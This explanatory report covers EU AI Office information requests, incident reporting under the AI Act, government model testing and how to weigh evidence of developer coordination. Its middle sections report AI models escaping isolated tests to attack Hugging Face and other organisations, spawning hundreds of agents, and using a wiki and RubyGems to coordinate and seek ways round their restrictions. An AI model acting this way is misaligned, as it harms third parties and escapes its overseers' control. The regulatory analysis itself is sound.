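The AI Office sent its first requests for information in the week beginning Monday 24 August 2026. In an interview published on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner in charge of technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives the date as 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is too late and may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen wrote the following weekend, quoted in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

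The office sent one set of requests to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model once the public can use it. Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first. On 9 October she confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic and that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

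The other set, on copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The AI Act has required providers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, although the Commission could not enforce this for the first year. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, March 2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries. It assessed five summaries from other developers and passed all but the one for Microsoft's Phi model. The best came from Swiss AI, which makes the open-source model Apertus.

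If small research teams could write an adequate summary, the large developers almost certainly could too. Blankvoort and colleagues think developers became secretive about training data to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. A rival could learn from a detailed list of sources, and a publisher could use it in a copyright suit. But neither motive removes the duty to publish a summary, so a provider that owed one and did not publish it may be in breach.

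Reports differ on how the Commission chose the 30 companies. According to Mondaq, they had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Euractiv reported that Virkkunen described companies that had failed to do one or the other. By her account, a company that had published its summary could still have received a request for ignoring informal questions about copyright.

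On either account, the companies' shared silence is not evidence that they agreed to it. The Commission wrote to them because they had not published or replied, so they would look uniform whether or not they had coordinated. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that they were also spread across the United States, Europe and Asia. A few large developers might gain by breaking a rule together, but 30 companies would struggle to organise such a plan and keep it secret. Each already had its own reasons to say little. Ten of them finishing their summaries and then all cancelling publication in the same week would be better evidence of an agreement.

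### How the companies answered

In November Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the largest companies had replied to the safety questions, which covered outside testing and monitoring, and that the AI Office was analysing the answers (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She was not referring to the questions about training data. On the public record the companies have complied, although the office may still find their answers incomplete. The analysis could take a while. Before August, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

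Mätzler notes that the office headed the letter "Simple request for information", the AI Act's term for optional questions about AI systems. These letters concerned models, so the companies had to answer, but the heading might have given a company an excuse for not replying. Euractiv reported that if a company stayed silent, the Commission could send a second request and then fine the company if it ignored that too. A second request would give a company that had overlooked the first another chance to answer, and a company that had promised its rivals not to answer would have to decide again whether to keep the promise.

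### Models that broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model it had not yet released. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, so that it could measure their full ability. OpenAI described the test environment as highly isolated, but the models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. ECO reported that they had generated more than 700 agents to do it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests.

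An EU official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public and would supply more details (TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI*). A Commission spokesman had already confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the mid-July Hugging Face attack. Because the Commission received the notices, its confirmation is better evidence than a company's claim to have been open. The first notices look like compliance with the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. The companies submitted them a few days before the Commission could fine anyone for failing to report.

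Borak lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose models were involved in hacking incidents, and Britain's data protection regulator has questioned all three about recent tests and uses of AI agents. But the EU official spoke only about OpenAI and Anthropic, so there is no basis for judging whether Meta reported promptly, late or not at all.

Two further cases became known in September. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German wiki for developers, to store results, exchange links and leave hints for later agents. Some looked for ways round their own restrictions or tried to exploit security flaws in the site. Four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026).

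The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when. The date would help show whether OpenAI complied with its reporting duty. If OpenAI reported the activity soon after discovering it, it complied. If it knew in July but reported only after the researchers published their findings, the delay could be a breach. OpenAI may also have learned about the wiki from the researchers, in which case it could not have reported the activity any earlier.

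The other case involved RubyGems, a platform for software developers that OpenAI's models had reportedly used to communicate before they broke into Hugging Face (etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026)). A Commission spokesman said the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Of the possible breaches in the European record of the 2026 incidents, this is the clearest, but the AI Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. OpenAI could also argue that it had already reported the attack that the RubyGems activity led to.

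Some lawyers raise a broader objection, that the AI Act's research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models outside the Act's scope, Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). If they are right, a developer could lawfully refuse to report what happened in such a test. Hugging Face might reasonably reply that a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model responsible has been released. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

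### What the Commission thought was missing

Constantin, citing Euronews, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the July incidents, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had been filing incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

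The AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts helped to write the questions. The office asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. These questions make it much harder to answer selectively. A company that knew of nine breaches but described only the two that newspapers had covered would be giving an incomplete answer and could be fined.

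Virkkunen also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. That would explain some of the gaps without any concealment, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A developer that had failed to monitor its models properly would still have breached a separate duty under the AI Act. To prove deception, an investigator would need evidence such as a log showing that staff had found a breach before the company gave an answer that left it out. Virkkunen complained about missing information but did not accuse either company of lying.

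The incidents provide no evidence that the two companies discussed what to disclose. Anthropic announced its incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement, but news of a rival's escaped model gives a company an obvious reason to search its own logs. The companies might also have warned each other about the weakness that let the models out. Such a warning would probably be a good idea, and would matter to a regulator only if the companies had also discussed what to withhold from the regulator.

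According to ECO, Virkkunen said that several US states were also investigating. But a break-in that hurt nobody might fall outside California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer could be in breach of EU rules for leaving out an incident that California law did not require it to report.

### Testing by governments

Before August 2026 the European Commission depended on developers' goodwill for access to their models. OpenAI approached it and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced a similar offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos. The Commission's spokesman avoided a journalist's question about whether it had requested access to the model, so Anthropic may not have refused a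 request.

Anthropic said it was limiting Mythos to selected technology and cybersecurity companies. This had a security argument behind it, because each extra organisation with access to a powerful hacking model is another place someone might steal it from. When journalists asked the Commission how it would protect a model in its own hands, its spokesman gave no specifics.

By late July Anthropic had given access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Swissinfo reported that the Commission was still negotiating terms for its own tests because it wanted to avoid putting essential infrastructure at risk or letting Anthropic obtain sensitive information. The Commission's conditions therefore caused part of the delay. Anthropic could lawfully hold back a model during these talks. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to have agreed to keep the Commission out, since OpenAI's offer would have broken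 such an agreement almost at once.

The position has changed since then. Virkkunen had said that access to models would become mandatory where necessary once the AI Office's powers took effect. According to etailment, the Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, and has discussed them with OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can still negotiate over security, but missing a deadline set by the Commission could be a breach.

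Testing remains voluntary in Britain and the United States, so Anthropic acted lawfully when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute. OpenAI gave the institute GPT-6 Astra, even though the White House asked both companies to hold back new models. Developers that supplied models to CAISI, the US testing centre, gave more than any law required, though the number of evaluations CAISI has completed does not measure how much access its testers had each time.

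At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers promised to assess the risks of their frontier models, to consider outside evaluations as appropriate, and to explain what part governments and other outsiders played in the assessments. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, and published a short one some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring the commitments and had given the model to outside testers, but the UK AI Security Institute had received it only after the release.

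The parliamentarians' complaint was fair to the spirit of the promise, since testers can do little to influence a release that has already happened. Google could point to the words "as appropriate", which let it decide when outside testing was needed. Whichever side was right, Google had not defied mandated oversight, because no law required it to give testers access. The dispute also produced no evidence that Google had consulted a rival about that access.

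Google accepted more testing in May 2026, when it joined Microsoft and xAI in agreeing to let CAISI examine models before release. It would now risk a penalty under California's SB 53 if it again released a model before publishing a safety report, but giving British testers late access again would still be lawful.

### The FTC's demands and the people who could testify

AI companies have less choice in the US Federal Trade Commission's 2026 inquiry than they do with CAISI, because the FTC has demanded documents and testimony. A company that thinks a demand is too broad can ask the agency to narrow it. If the company still refuses, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce the demand. Objecting in this way is lawful, but shredding the documents may be a crime. Receiving a demand does not show that a company has breached or concealed anything.

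Lawyers for companies under the same investigation often share legal research and discuss common defences. This is normally lawful, but they are not allowed to agree on a false account of what happened. An email between two companies' lawyers would therefore be weak evidence of obstruction until an investigator knew its purpose, and legal privilege might keep the investigator from reading it.

Employees can tell regulators what the documents leave out, unless they are afraid to speak. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and would remove the provision. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to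 get permission before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any reward for doing so.

The complaint alleges a possible breach of SEC rules, which prohibit agreements that impede people from reporting violations to the agency. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports. An engineer without a lawyer may not distinguish a promise not to criticise a company in public from a ban on talking to a regulator, and may stay silent in both cases. The allegations concerned one company's treatment of its own staff. Similar clauses at a rival would not show that the two companies had agreed on them, since employers often copy standard contracts or hire the same law firms.

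The EU's AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. It could serve people whom California's whistleblower rules for safety staff do not cover, such as an engineer at a supplier who saw two developers comparing their draft answers.

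### What evidence of coordination would look like

Companies often act at the same time because of something outside the industry, even when it can look like coordination. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* reports that ten developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have changed or agreed to change their data protection practices in Britain. They did so because the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, had pressed all of them. xAI was not on the list, and the regulator will instead investigate it for possible violations.

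| Evidence | What it could show | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals exchanged draft answers before sending them to a regulator | They decided together what to disclose | They were agreeing on technical terms or writing a joint lobbying paper |
| Several companies changed course at the same time, each against its own interest | Each relied on the others to do the same | A new law, an official request or a shared security threat |
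| Notes of a meeting | What the companies promised one another | They discussed safety standards and promised nothing |
| An insider's testimony | Who knew about a plan and what they intended | The witness misunderstood or has a grievance |

The value of each piece of evidence depends on how often it would turn up without an agreement. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigator starts by thinking there is a 5 per cent chance that three developers have agreed to withhold test results. All three then send vague reports. Developers would do this 80 per cent of the time with an agreement and 40 per cent of the time without one, because vague reports suit each of them anyway. The chance of an agreement therefore rises only to about 10 per cent.

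Suppose instead that all three companies leave out the same test and explain the omission with the same unusual sentence, and that one of them loses a hospital contract as a result. If this would happen in half of the cases with an agreement and in 1 per cent of those without, the chance of an agreement rises to about 72 per cent. That would justify an investigation, but a prosecutor would still want a message or a witness, because the companies might have copied the sentence from a template a consultant sold to all of them.

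The AI Office's experts may be able to compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, since the office asked both companies about the same subject on the same day in November. If the replies have different gaps, that would suggest each company made its own decisions or had its own blind spots. If both left out the same kind of incident, the office could ask each company separately who wrote its answer and who outside the company saw a draft.
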